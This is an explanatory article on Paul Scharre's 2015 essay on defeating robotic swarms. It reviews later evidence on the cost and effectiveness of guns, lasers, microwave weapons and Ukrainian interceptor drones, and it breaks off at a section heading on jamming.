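# Paul Scharre's "Counter-Swarm: A Guide to Defeating Robotic Swarms" (2015)

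## What did Scharre argue in 2015, and why?

A robotic swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate and adapt their movements to one another so that they act as a whole. On 31 March 2015 the national security website War on the Rocks published *Counter-Swarm*, a short article by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre about how an armed force might defeat such a swarm. Scharre (2015) grouped the possible defences into destroying the swarm, collapsing it, trapping it or hijacking it. He then asked how a military could protect its own swarms from the same attacks. Part of his answer was to keep people in charge of some decisions, so that an enemy who broke into the machines would still have to imitate a human commander.

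The article is the last of six in a series called "The Coming Swarm", and it relies on definitions and reasoning from the earlier five.

### The author and the setting

Scharre served as an infantryman in the US Army's 75th Ranger Regiment, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. In a TIME profile, he traces his interest in robots to a roadside bomb in Iraq in 2007. He expected a technician in a protective suit to defuse it, but a small robot arrived instead. From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He led the working group there that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to *Robotics revolutionary*, an interview for a US Army magazine (Roth, 2017). By 2015 he directed the 20YY Warfare Initiative at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

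Scharre was concerned that the US arsenal was shrinking as it grew more expensive. In *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), the third article of the series, he reported that the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22% and 27% after inflation between 2001 and 2008, while the number of ships fell by 10% and aircraft by 20%. He quoted an old joke by the aerospace executive Norm Augustine that, if the trend continued, the whole defence budget in 2054 would buy a single combat aircraft for the services to share.

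A small fleet of excellent machines had worked well against enemies with unguided weapons, but it is a liability against enemies with guided missiles, who can concentrate their fire on its few targets. In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, Scharre (2015) proposed robots as a solution. A vehicle with nobody aboard can take more risks, so its makers can build it cheaply and its owners can accept losing some. Spreading the same fighting power over many such vehicles forces the enemy to use more ammunition, and each loss removes much less strength than the loss of one expensive ship or aircraft. A large enough salvo also saturates the defence, meaning that more weapons arrive at once than it can engage in time.

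The Pentagon was already looking for such ideas. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defence, announced a search for a "third offset strategy", a new technological edge to follow the nuclear weapons of the early Cold War and the stealth aircraft and precision weapons of the 1970s. Hagel named robotics and autonomous systems among the fields to explore, as FitzGerald and Brimley recorded in *Press Note* (2014). They also disclosed that Bob Work, the deputy secretary leading the effort, had been chief executive of CNAS. CNAS (2014) had launched its own project, Beyond Offset, a few weeks before Hagel spoke, and the War on the Rocks series came out under the project's name. Scharre was writing for officials who were already half persuaded and whom his colleagues knew well, which may be why he spends so little time arguing that swarms will matter.

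Scharre (2014) had made that case at length in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, published in October 2014. He argued that swarms would bring more mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield, and that the first militaries to learn to use them would gain a significant advantage. When CNAS (2014) released the report, it listed recommendations that included multi-year experiments in controlling many vehicles together, a study of cheap swarming aircraft, and a defensive use of swarms, in which autonomous boats would protect warships against fast attack craft.

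### What a swarm is, and why robots suit it

Scharre wrote in the third article that "a deluge is not a swarm." A deluge is a massed attack in which many drones or missiles are sent together, each on its own course. Suppose fifty drones fly at a ship, and the ship's guns destroy the ten heading for its radar. If the drones are following programmed routes, as in a massed attack, the radar is now safe, but in a swarm some of the other forty detect the loss and change course to attack the radar.

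A swarm can coordinate without a clever leader. Scharre gives the example of ants finding the shortest route to food. Each ant leaves a trail of scent as it walks home. Ants on the shorter route get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there, more ants follow it, and the colony settles on that route even though no ant has compared the two. Robot swarms can work by similarly simple rules, but people design them and set their task, the robots can be of several kinds, and they can send one another complex messages over long distances.

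How the robots coordinate determines what an enemy can attack. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, described four arrangements, running from the most centralised to the least:

- a central planner collects reports from every robot and gives each one its task;
- "squad leaders" direct small groups and answer to controllers above them;
- the robots send one another messages and settle on a plan by voting or by bidding for tasks;
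- each robot simply reacts to what the others do, as birds in a flock react to their neighbours.

Scharre uses the term "co-observation" for coordination in which robots watch one another and send no messages. A central planner can reach a good plan quickly but needs a lot of bandwidth. A swarm that coordinates by co-observation needs none, and it has no commander whom an enemy could capture or impersonate, but its own side cannot fully predict what it will do.

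Scharre drew his account of swarming's place in military history from two analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, which Scharre dated to 2005, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000) distinguished four forms of fighting. In a melee, everyone fights alone. Massed formations, such as the Greek phalanx, fight in ranks. In maneuver, several formations move separately and support one another. In swarming, many small, dispersed units strike from all directions. Each form requires more organisation and communication than the one before. Scharre presented the forms as a sequence in which each beats the one before it. Arquilla and Ronfeldt were more careful, and expected all four to persist.

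Arquilla and Ronfeldt were also thinking mainly of people. Their swarm was a force of platoon-sized "pods" of well-informed soldiers, and in *Swarming* (2003) they complained that some military circles saw swarming as a speciality of autonomous machines. Scharre preferred machines because swarming needs information to flow quickly among all the members, and it needs members the commander is willing to lose, since an isolated one may meet a larger force. Cheap robots meet both conditions more easily than soldiers do. Controlling every vehicle remotely would take too many operators and slow everything down, so large numbers of robots have to coordinate by themselves. Swarming also requires commanders to hand much of the control to whoever is closest to the fighting, which Scharre thought was perhaps the hardest condition for armies to accept. In a robot swarm, commanders would be handing that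 control to software.

### The threat and the four defences

*Counter-Swarm* lists options for defeating robotic swarms, which Scharre introduces as ideas that people were exploring. He does not report any trials of them against a swarm, estimate what they would cost to field, or rank them.

Scharre begins with the low cost of drones. In 2015, a few hundred dollars bought one that could fly itself to programmed GPS coordinates. A group without an air force could load many of them with explosives or crude chemical or biological agents, and each would be something like a roadside bomb that could fly and seek out its victims. Scharre asks the reader to imagine hundreds of them aimed at the windows of the Oval Office, an open-air event or the deck of an aircraft carrier, and says commercial technology already made this possible.

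This is looser than Scharre's own definition of a swarm. Drones that each fly to a programmed point are not coordinating, so what he describes could just as well be a deluge, a massed attack without coordination. Destroying the drones works equally well against either, but collapsing or trapping a swarm means interfering with its coordination, and a deluge has none.

**Destroy.** Scharre's first concern about shooting down drones is cost. Using a million-dollar missile against a thousand-dollar drone gives a cost-exchange ratio (what the defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker paid for it) of a thousand to one. He considers two cheaper alternatives, lasers and rail guns, the latter of which use electricity to launch a projectile. The US Navy had already shot down a drone with a laser and planned to test a rail gun at sea in 2016. Rapid-firing guns such as the Navy's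 Phalanx might also work if their radars could pick out small, slow, low-flying objects. He concedes that a whole swarm is a harder target than one drone because, as he explains in his second article, a laser engages one target at a time and generally needs several seconds for each.

Scharre argued that a defender could shoot down an attacking swarm with another swarm, which he called a "counter-swarm". This is worthwhile if the defending swarm is cheaper or better than the attacking one. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School were working towards an aerial dogfight of fifty drones against fifty. Scharre suspected that better algorithms might matter more than better aircraft in such a fight, because algorithms determine how quickly the drones react and how well they cooperate.

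All these methods target the drones one by one. A high-power microwave weapon, which disrupts or destroys the electronics of everything in its beam, might disable an entire swarm at once. Because its range was short in 2015, Scharre saw it as a last line of defence, or as something to mount on a vehicle that goes out to meet the swarm.

To **collapse** a swarm, the defender breaks the links between the robots but leaves the robots themselves intact. Jamming their radio messages forces them to act as individuals that can't support one another. The defender still has to destroy them, but they are easier to pick off. Robots that coordinate by watching one another (co-observation) have no messages to jam, but Scharre points out that the defender can still blind them with smoke or other "noise" in whatever part of the spectrum they use to see one another.

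Scharre also suggests trapping a swarm by exploiting its coordination instead of disrupting it. He compares this to the buffalo jump, in which Native American hunters used the animals' herding instinct to drive whole herds over a cliff. A defender might likewise channel a swarm into bad terrain, encircle it with another swarm, or squeeze or scatter it until its numbers no longer help. This is the least developed of his proposals. He names no weapon, experiment or research programme for it, and does not explain how a defender would learn the rules that the enemy's robots follow, which the defender would need to know to herd them.

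Scharre calls **hijacking** a swarm the ultimate tactic and illustrates it with two animals. The West African rubber frog secretes a chemical that stops an aggressive stinging ant from attacking it, then spends the dry season safe in the ants' humid nest. Engineers call this spoofing, which means feeding a system false signals so that it acts on wrong information. The queen of a slave-making ant, *Polyergus breviceps*, enters the colony of another species, kills its queen and takes command of the whole colony, and the workers raise her young. Scharre lists three military counterparts: falsifying the data that the robots receive, planting signals in their surroundings to trigger a certain behaviour, and hacking their communications directly.

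In the fifth article of the series, however, Scharre wrote that a swarm without a central controller cannot be hijacked as a whole, although an enemy might capture parts of it. The slave-making ant can take over a colony because the colony has a queen.

### Protecting one's own swarm

An enemy can try to use a defender's countermeasures against the defender's own swarm. Under the heading "Counter-Countermeasures", Scharre distinguishes how easily an enemy can break into a system from how much damage follows. He argues that a break-in could do more damage when the system is autonomous, though he does not claim that autonomous systems are easier to break into. To steal a remotely piloted aircraft, an enemy has to reproduce the whole stream of control data that its pilot sends, which is laborious for one aircraft and more so for many. A highly autonomous aircraft flies itself, so an intruder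 needs only to change its instructions, conceivably with a few lines of code, and no one is on board to switch it off.

He offers two remedies. One is to decentralise command so that there is no single point to capture. The other, which he calls paradoxical, is to require a person's approval for certain actions. People have common sense and may notice that something is wrong when a machine would accept false data. If the swarm will not act without approval, the enemy also has to forge that approval. Scharre calls people in this role "human firewalls". He rules out giving up automation altogether, because that would mean giving up swarms and any vehicle that can carry on when its radio link fails. He concludes that machines should do much of the work, but that people should stay "in the loop" for grave decisions, above all the use of force, meaning that the machine stops and waits until someone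 approves.

This fits what he wrote elsewhere that year. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), Scharre wrote that machine intelligence was better than people at narrow tasks but "brittle", meaning liable to fail badly outside the conditions its programmers had foreseen. As an example, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee in November that automation had played a part when the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 (*Future of Warfare*, 2015). He recommended "human circuit breakers" even if they caused some delay. He also told the senators that at least 30 countries already had automated defences, because a saturation attack could overwhelm human operators.

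### "The enemy gets a vote"

Scharre argues that a military wary of these risks is not entirely free to wait, because others will build swarms anyway. His argument has four premises.

Scharre argued that the technology comes from the commercial sector, so anyone can buy it. Robots get their autonomy from software, which people can copy and modify cheaply. America's rivals face fewer institutional obstacles because they have invested less in expensive ships and aircraft and are less attached to the habits that go with them. Individual robots are also cheap enough to sacrifice.

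The premise about commercial technology was the easiest to check in 2015, since the drones were on sale online. Scharre offers an explanation for the premise about rivals, but no example of a rival that had moved faster. He may have been drawing on his years in the Pentagon. In the interview with Roth, he said that the Air Force had expanded its round-the-clock drone patrols from about a dozen to more than 60 only because Robert Gates, then defence secretary, forced it to. The premise about software is hard to reconcile with his remark that the best algorithms may win a battle between swarms. If software spreads so easily, a lead in algorithms will be short, and a military has to keep renewing it. Scharre seems to have accepted this, since he had already called for sustained rapid innovation in his 2014 report.

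He closes with a list of changes that he wants in American military thinking:

- Commanders should give a swarm its mission and stop thinking in terms of piloting each vehicle.
- The services should use the autonomy that exists and stop waiting for "full autonomy". In the opening article of the series, *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Scharre had called that term meaningless, because every machine does some tasks alone and leaves others to people. What counts is enough autonomy for the job.
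- Buyers should judge capability per dollar, and value numbers accordingly.
- Planners should care whether the swarm as a whole survives, and accept the loss of single robots.
- The Pentagon already had a slogan, "payloads over platforms", meaning that the sensors and weapons aboard a ship or aircraft matter more than the vehicle. Scharre adds "software over payloads", since software is the quickest part to update.
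- Everyone should stop thinking of "unmanned" systems as replacements for people, and treat swarms as one more tool for those who fight.

All six concern how the United States should build, buy and command its own swarms. Although the article is a guide to defeating swarms, Scharre doesn't say which of the defences the Pentagon should pay for first.

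## Can a swarm be shot down at a price the defender can afford?

Scharre's first worry about shooting drones down was the price of the missile, and he compared a million-dollar missile with a thousand-dollar drone. The Pentagon still shares this worry. In September 2026, an official whose office funds laser weapons complained that US forces were using multi-million-dollar systems against $1,000 drones, and called this "completely unsustainable" (Lawrence, 2026). Both comparisons use round numbers, and real prices change the answer a good deal.

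### What a shot costs

A cost-exchange ratio above one means the defender spends more to stop a weapon than the attacker paid for it. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) is a report from CNAS, a think tank where Scharre has worked. It lists what the United States pays for its interceptors, the missiles, rockets and drones it fires to destroy incoming weapons. The Iranian Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and is destroyed when it hits its target. The report estimates its price at $20,000 to $50,000. The table uses the report's prices and assumes that each shot destroys one Shahed.

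| Weapon | Price per shot | Ratio against a $20,000 Shahed | Ratio against a $50,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20mm gun round | $80 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| APKWS II guided rocket | $24,900 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Coyote interceptor | $126,500 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Stinger short-range missile | $480,000 | 24 | 9.6 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1,370,000 | 69 | 27 |
| SM-6 naval missile | $5,950,000 | 298 | 119 |

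None of these ratios reaches Scharre's thousand to one, because a Shahed costs 20 to 50 times as much as the drone he had in mind. The ratios are far worse for the defender against small commercial drones. A DJI Mavic 3 quadcopter costs about $2,000, so a Coyote would cost 63 times as much as its target and an SM-6 nearly 3,000 times as much.

One shot per drone is also a generous assumption. The US Navy fires about two interceptors at each incoming missile in case one fails, and doing the same against Shaheds would double the cost ratio. Guns fire far more rounds at each target. The Army's land-based version of the Phalanx gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. At $80 a round, that is $6,000 a second. Firing for a little over three seconds costs as much as the cheapest Shahed, and firing for a third of a second costs as much as a Mavic. A two-second burst costs $12,000, far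 more than a single round but still half as much as a guided rocket.

Navy leaders object that the cost ratio matters less than the ships and sailors at risk, Pettyjohn and Campbell report. This seems right for a single engagement. If a ship is worth $2 billion, even without counting the crew, a $6 million missile is worth firing when it lowers the chance of losing the ship by at least 0.3 percentage points, whatever the drone cost.

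The price of a drone matters once the attacker can keep sending more, as Yemen's Houthi movement did in its attacks on Red Sea shipping. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that US ships and aircraft shot down 480 Houthi drones between November 2023 and January 2025. The Houthis did not directly damage any US warships, which supports the Navy's view. But the Navy spent over a billion dollars on interceptors, firing 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6s, 20 SM-3s and 20 shorter-range Evolved Seasparrows. John Phelan, the navy secretary, called the remaining stocks "dangerously low".

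The ships also fired at ballistic and cruise missiles, and aircraft shot down some of the drones, so dividing the billion dollars by 480 would not give the cost of stopping a drone. If the two counts cover roughly the same months, those 240 ship-launched missiles could have shot down at most half of the drones.

The best reply to the Navy's objection is therefore that interceptors run out. A ship cannot easily reload its missile tubes at sea, and the United States buys few interceptors compared with the number of drones an enemy might send. The Army bought 172 Coyotes in 2022 and 203 in 2023. Russia launched 2,500 drones at Ukraine in one week of May 2026, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Pettyjohn and Campbell think the Houthis were trying to exhaust the US force until a ship ran short of missiles and they could hit it. On this view, a low price matters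 mainly because it lets the defender stock more interceptors.

US crews looked for cheaper weapons during the campaign. A sailor on the destroyer USS Mason experimented with the ship's 5-inch gun, for which a destroyer carries 600 shells, and Air Force F-16s began shooting drones down with guided rockets. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest that the Navy also consider saving its best missiles for the most dangerous threats. The risk is that a crew that waits until a drone comes within range of a gun has fewer chances to hit it. The Navy fires its longest-range weapon first so that it has time to try again if it misses. In the same campaign, a Houthi cruise missile got past a destroyer's outer defences, and the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down less than a mile away.

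### Running out of time

An attacker can still saturate a defence that has plenty of cheap ammunition. The number of drones that one gun or launcher can stop is roughly the time available divided by the time it needs per target.

In an invented example, a gun can hit drones from two kilometres away and needs five seconds to aim at one, destroy it and turn to the next. Drones flying at 50 metres a second take 40 seconds to cover the two kilometres, so the gun can stop eight. If nine arrive together, one gets through, even if the gun never misses and has ammunition left. If the drones fly twice as fast, the gun has only 20 seconds and stops four. A second gun doubles the number if the crews don't aim at the same drones.

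A massed attack can saturate a defence in this way without coordination in flight, as long as the drones arrive at about the same time. A swarm could make defence harder by spreading out, so that the gun must turn further between targets, or by sending more drones to whichever side the gun isn't covering.

The invented drones above fly at 180 kilometres an hour, about the top speed of the propeller-driven Shahed. Russia now also uses faster, jet-powered versions. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones can cut the time Ukraine's mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. At five seconds per target, a crew that could have engaged twelve drones would have time for one.

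### Guns, lasers and the railgun

Guns have done well against slow drones. The land-based Phalanx was one of the weapons that worked for an Army brigade defending bases in the Middle East in 2023 and 2024, while the prototypes the brigade tried there failed. But Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that the 30mm cannon on one of the Army's newer air defence vehicles fires only 200 rounds a minute, too few to put up the "wall of bullets" needed against a small drone. They recommend shells with proximity fuses, which burst near the target and scatter fragments, so a near miss can still bring the drone down.

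The main weakness of guns is their short range, which means every site needs its own. In a CNAS planning exercise on a war over Taiwan, teams had to defend US forces from scripted Chinese drone attacks. The team defending Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles, had ample defences against the first two attacks because its positions could cover one another. On the Philippine island of Mindanao, the air bases were about 100 miles apart, and there were too few short-range weapons to defend them all.

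A laser may solve the cost problem, since each shot uses only electricity and there is no ammunition to run out. But it is slow against a swarm because it must hold its beam on each drone for seconds, known as dwell time. Dust, humidity and bad weather weaken the beam. The power supply and cooling make a laser bulky, which is awkward for troops on the move.

By 2025, no American directed-energy weapon, whether laser or high-power microwave, had reached full operational deployment, despite $3.3 billion of spending over ten years, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. In 2024 the Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to defend bases in the Middle East, where soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. Pettyjohn and Campbell suspect that the Army had not tested them enough, partly because it restricts firing lasers into the sky for fear of damaging satellites and other objects. The Army then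 proposed cutting $4.8 billion in planned funding for a larger, 300-kilowatt laser.

The military has since used lasers against drones at the US border, according to the U.S. Army's *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*. The Department of War is also paying for prototypes of a laser that fits in a container. It says the laser should cost much less per interception than conventional weapons.

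Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* that the Pentagon chose three lasers and one microwave weapon in October 2026 for a congressionally ordered trial at US bases. AeroVironment, Boeing and Kord make the lasers, and Epirus makes the microwave weapon. Service members will operate and maintain the weapons for a year. The Pentagon did not disclose how many it would field or what they would cost.

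One aim of the trial is to find out the cost. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs it, said in August that the military had already proved that both kinds of weapon can defeat a drone. In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military to host directed energy 'shoot-off' amid governmentwide counter-drone push*, he said he wanted figures that would let the armed services compare the weapons with ordinary interceptors. Janes quotes him asking for the "fully burdened cost", which includes owning and running the weapon as well as firing it.

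Ross was sceptical of judging these weapons by the price per shot, and gave the example of a system that costs $6 million to buy. Even if power and maintenance were free, it would have to shoot down 48 drones before the cost per kill fell below the price of a Coyote. To match a $3,000 interceptor drone like those Ukraine uses, it would have to shoot down 2,000. A laser could pay for itself at a base attacked every night, but probably not at one that sees a few intruders a year. Buying more of them should lower the purchase price, and the official whom Lawrence quoted wants the services to order them "by the dozens or hundreds". Ross also planned a contest in Arizona in December 2026, with immediate orders for the systems that performed well.

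The railgun that Scharre mentioned has done worst. The Navy never carried out the sea trial planned for 2016, and in 2021 it stopped funding the project to free money for other weapons, including hypersonic missiles and lasers. Part of the work survived because ordinary guns can fire the railgun's projectile. In 2020, an Army howitzer used one to shoot down a target standing in for a cruise missile. The Trump administration revived the idea of a railgun in December 2025, when it announced a new class of battleship designed to carry one.

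### Drones against drones

Of these options, Scharre seems to have preferred the defending swarm. When he wrote, the Naval Postgraduate School was working towards a battle of fifty drones against fifty. It got as far as ten against ten in February 2017, flying against a team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Two months later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which the Army, Navy and Air Force academies fought mock battles with up to 25 drones a side. Both events showed that software could manage an aerial fight between groups of drones. Because the shots were simulated, neither event measured how many real drones a defending swarm would destroy or what each kill would cost.

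Much better evidence on cost comes from Ukraine, which uses a simpler kind of defence. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains how it works. Radars, microphones and cameras detect a Shahed and track its course. An operator launches a small electric quadcopter towards it, and the quadcopter's onboard computer uses its camera to steer the last part of the chase. This automation raised the success rate and reduced the skill operators needed. Each interceptor pursues its own target, so the interceptors are not a defending swarm in Scharre's sense, but they bear out his hope that drones could be a cheap defence against other drones.

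Ukraine produces interceptor drones on a scale that no missile programme approaches. It made 100,000 in 2025, and its front-line units received over 1,500 a day in December and January, Air Force Times (2026) reported. In February, interceptor drones made 70% of the Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security. A Ukrainian defence official quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026) said the interceptors cost up to $3,000 on average and let Ukraine stop up to 90% of Shahed-type drones.

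At one interceptor per kill, that price gives a cost-exchange ratio between 0.06 and 0.15. The true ratio must be higher, since some interceptors miss. The January numbers give a rough upper limit. Russia launched more than 6,000 missiles and drones that month, so Ukraine's units received fewer than eight interceptors for each one. If they had used every interceptor, the cost would have been at most about $23,000 per incoming weapon, close to the lowest estimate of a Shahed's price. These figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to present their defences favourably, but even if they exaggerated somewhat, the interceptors would still cost less than the drones they destroy.

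Russia responded by making its drones faster. Its first jet-powered model flew at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, about double the speed of the propeller version, and later ones reach 650, according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 launches in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Meduza cites estimates that the new drones cost several times as much as the old ones, so Russia has given up some of its cost advantage to escape the cheap interceptors. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, warns that Ukraine could lose the cheap layer that keeps its air defence affordable.

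By December, Ukraine's forces were stopping 95 to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, and at least 80% of the jet-powered ones, according to their commander-in-chief, General Mykhailo Drapatyi. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, also reports that F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet drones shot down, and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles. Even if a jet drone cost $250,000, five times the highest estimate for a Shahed, an AMRAAM air-to-air missile would cost more than five times as much as the drone. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, puts the cost of stopping one jet drone at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon.

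The 80% is a real improvement on September, when Ukraine intercepted about 55% of 2,730 jet drones, by President Zelensky's figures. But Russia has been launching more of them. In October Ukraine shot down 2,688, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026), nearly as many as Russia had launched in September. Ukraine failed to intercept roughly 290 jet drones a week in September. In one week of late November it shot down 77% and missed 255, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. The interception rate had risen by more than 20 percentage points, but the number of drones Ukraine failed to shoot down each week had fallen by only about a tenth.

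Ukrainian companies are now trying to restore the cheap defence with faster interceptors. Kullab and Yurchuk (2026) reported in October, in *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, that the companies are building their own jet engines and training AI to help guide the chase. One new model had shot down jet drones by September and was moving towards mass production. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told NV's radio station that designing an interceptor to match the jets was possible, but that making enough of them at a price Ukraine could afford was harder.

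## Can a whole swarm be disabled at once, or turned against itself?

Guns, missiles and interceptor drones stop attackers one at a time, so enough attackers arriving together will overwhelm them. Scharre's other ideas treat the swarm as a single target. A high-power microwave weapon would disable all the robots at once, while jamming, herding and hijacking would interfere with how they coordinate. Of these, only the microwave weapon has repeatedly brought down large groups of drones, mostly in demonstrations.

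### Microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon emits a beam of intense radio energy. A drone's wires and circuits pick up the energy as an antenna would, and the resulting surge of current disrupts or burns out the electronics. A jammer can only drown out signals that a drone is trying to receive, but a microwave weapon also works on drones that aren't receiving any. Its beam is wide enough to hit several drones at once.

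The best-known trial took place on 26 August 2025 at Camp Atterbury, a military base in Indiana. Epirus (2025), the Californian maker of the Leonidas microwave weapon, reported that the weapon disabled all 61 drones flown that day. Twelve of them flew in four small tests. In one, two drones flew close together, an audience member chose the one on the right, and Leonidas brought it down while the other kept flying. In another, three drones approached from each side, and Leonidas disabled one group and then the other. In the final test, a single pulse brought down 49 drones flying together. Journalists were among the guests, according to Army Recognition's *US Army Demonstrates Epirus Leonidas Electromagnetic Weapon to Neutralize 49 Drones Simultaneously* (2025).

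The British Army had tested a similar weapon in Wales that April. Soldiers defeated two swarms in a single engagement and brought down more than 100 drones over all the trials, according to government figures in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025). The government said the weapon had a range of up to one kilometre and cost ten pence a shot. In the same month, US soldiers fired their own microwave weapons in the Philippines, the first test in a tropical climate, according to *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025* (Sandall, 2025).

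More recent trials have had similar results. Scoles (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* that a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a swarm at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2026. In November the Turkish company ASELSAN said its EJDERHA weapon had disabled 51 drones at once, a number chosen to mark the company's 51st anniversary. The weapon had first disabled two cable-controlled drones about 1,000 metres away, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *ASELSAN says EJDERHA disables 51 drones at once*. The company's chief executive said EJDERHA was already in the field and in mass production.

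All these results come from the weapons' makers or from armed forces that were developing or demonstrating them. They are good evidence that one pulse can disable dozens of small drones, but weak evidence of how often it would do so in a war. The success rate can't be calculated from the British total of 100, because the government did not say how many drones it flew. Epirus did not publish the distances, and said it had "optimized" the event for people watching in person. Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that American trials in general create false confidence, because the targets are poor imitations of enemy drones and the tests of electromagnetic weapons are unrealistic.

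Epirus also called its 49 drones a swarm without saying that they coordinated. Coordination doesn't make a drone's circuits less vulnerable, but it affects where the drones are when the pulse arrives. Drones that fly in as one cluster are the ideal target for a microwave beam. A swarm that detects its losses could spread out and approach from all sides, and the weapon would then have to turn between groups, as Leonidas did with its two trios. It would still disable several drones per pulse, which is far better than a gun, but it might not stop the whole swarm at once as Scharre hoped it could.

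### The limits of a short-range weapon

Short range remains the main weakness, as it was in 2015. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the range at a few kilometres. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour crosses the British weapon's one-kilometre range in 20 seconds. If the weapon fails, the drones are already too close for anything else to stop them. A large airbase would need several weapons, and each could damage friendly electronics. An enemy could also attack the weapon with missiles that home in on its emissions.

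The size of the drones also matters. The US Army wanted its microwave weapon for drones of about 55 pounds or less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) System* (2026). The Shahed-136, which Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, weighs roughly eight times as much, so success against quadcopters is weak evidence that microwave weapons would stop it.

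Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to harden at least some of its drones against microwaves. Pak (2026), in *The Coming Wave of High-Powered Microwaves*, doubts that this will help much. He argues that metal shielding and surge protectors are heavy and expensive for drones meant to be light and cheap, and that a powerful enough weapon can overcome these protections anyway.

But he may underrate partial protection. The strength of the electric field in a radio beam is inversely proportional to distance, so if shielding lets only a tenth of the field through, the weapon has to be ten times closer to have the same effect. A range of two kilometres then shrinks to 200 metres, which the same drone crosses in four seconds. Pak's point about cost still matters, because shielding makes each drone more expensive, and large swarms depend on cheap drones.

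Sending the weapon out to meet the drones, as Scharre suggested, would extend its range. In July 2026, Lockheed Martin unveiled such a system, a reusable microwave weapon that launches from the ground (Tyson, 2026, *Lockheed Martin unveils counter-drone system*). The company says it can stop up to 50 drones in one mission, but that claim has not been tested in battle.

The US Army has been hesitant to buy microwave weapons. It ordered four prototypes from Epirus in January 2023 for $66.1 million, or about $16.5 million each, and later bought two more. By April 2026 it planned no further purchases, and the Congressional Research Service thought the Army would dispose of the weapons without issuing them widely. The purchase price of one prototype would buy about 130 Coyote interceptors. On that basis, the prototype would be cheaper than interceptors after three attacks like the Epirus finale,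 provided that one weapon could cover the whole site.

The Army is still pursuing the technology and was testing its own microwave weapon, the Honey Badger, in June 2026, according to *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* (Rozouvan, 2026). Leonidas is also the microwave weapon in the Pentagon's year-long trial at US bases, which should produce better evidence on upkeep and reliability than a demonstration can.

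### A swarm of 220 drones

The hardest attacks in Pettyjohn and Campbell's Taiwan exercise came last. The scenario began 42 days into the war, when both sides had used up most of their best missiles. Uncrewed boats released about 220 small drones against the US Marines' radars and missile launchers on Yonaguni. Two hundred were fast and carried three-pound bombs, and five larger "motherships" brought four more drones each. The swarm was autonomous and "self-healing", meaning it could reorganise itself after losses. Another 30 larger, jet-powered drones with a self-healing network attacked F-35 fighters on Mindanao.

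Pettyjohn and Campbell concluded that defences engaging drones one at a time will eventually be overwhelmed, and that microwaves are the only effective way to defeat a whole swarm of small drones at once.

The conclusion about swarms is an expert judgement, because the exercise did not measure how many drones would get through. Arithmetic supports the part about saturation. If one gun can stop eight drones, as in the earlier invented example, stopping 220 that arrive together would take 28 guns, even if none missed and no two chose the same target. The claim about microwaves is less secure, because the swarm in the exercise was scripted and couldn't spread out or attack the microwave weapon first.

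### How the swarm coordinates

The other three defences depend on how the enemy's robots coordinate. The table shows what a defender could gain from attacking each of Scharre's four control models. "Emergent coordination" is his term for robots that simply react to one another.

| Control model | If the defender jams the messages | If the defender takes over a robot or controller |
|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Every robot loses its source of orders | Taking over the planner could deliver the whole swarm |
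| Hierarchy | Squads lose touch with one another, but a squad may hold together if its own short links survive | A squad leader delivers a squad; the top controller might deliver everything |
| Consensus | Robots can't vote or bid, except with neighbours they can still hear | A captured robot can cast false votes or make false bids, which may distort the plan |
| Emergent coordination by co-observation | No direct effect, because there are no messages | The defender gains that robot, and perhaps some influence over the robots watching it |

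Scharre drew the conclusions about co-observation himself. The other entries follow from the way each model works.

A defender may not know which coordination model a swarm is using, and the swarm may change models during the fight. Scharre thought the best swarm would send messages while it had the bandwidth and fall back on decentralised decisions when it did not. Jamming such a swarm would make its coordination slower or cruder but would not end it. Jamming might even remove the central controller that a hijacker would need.

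### Jamming

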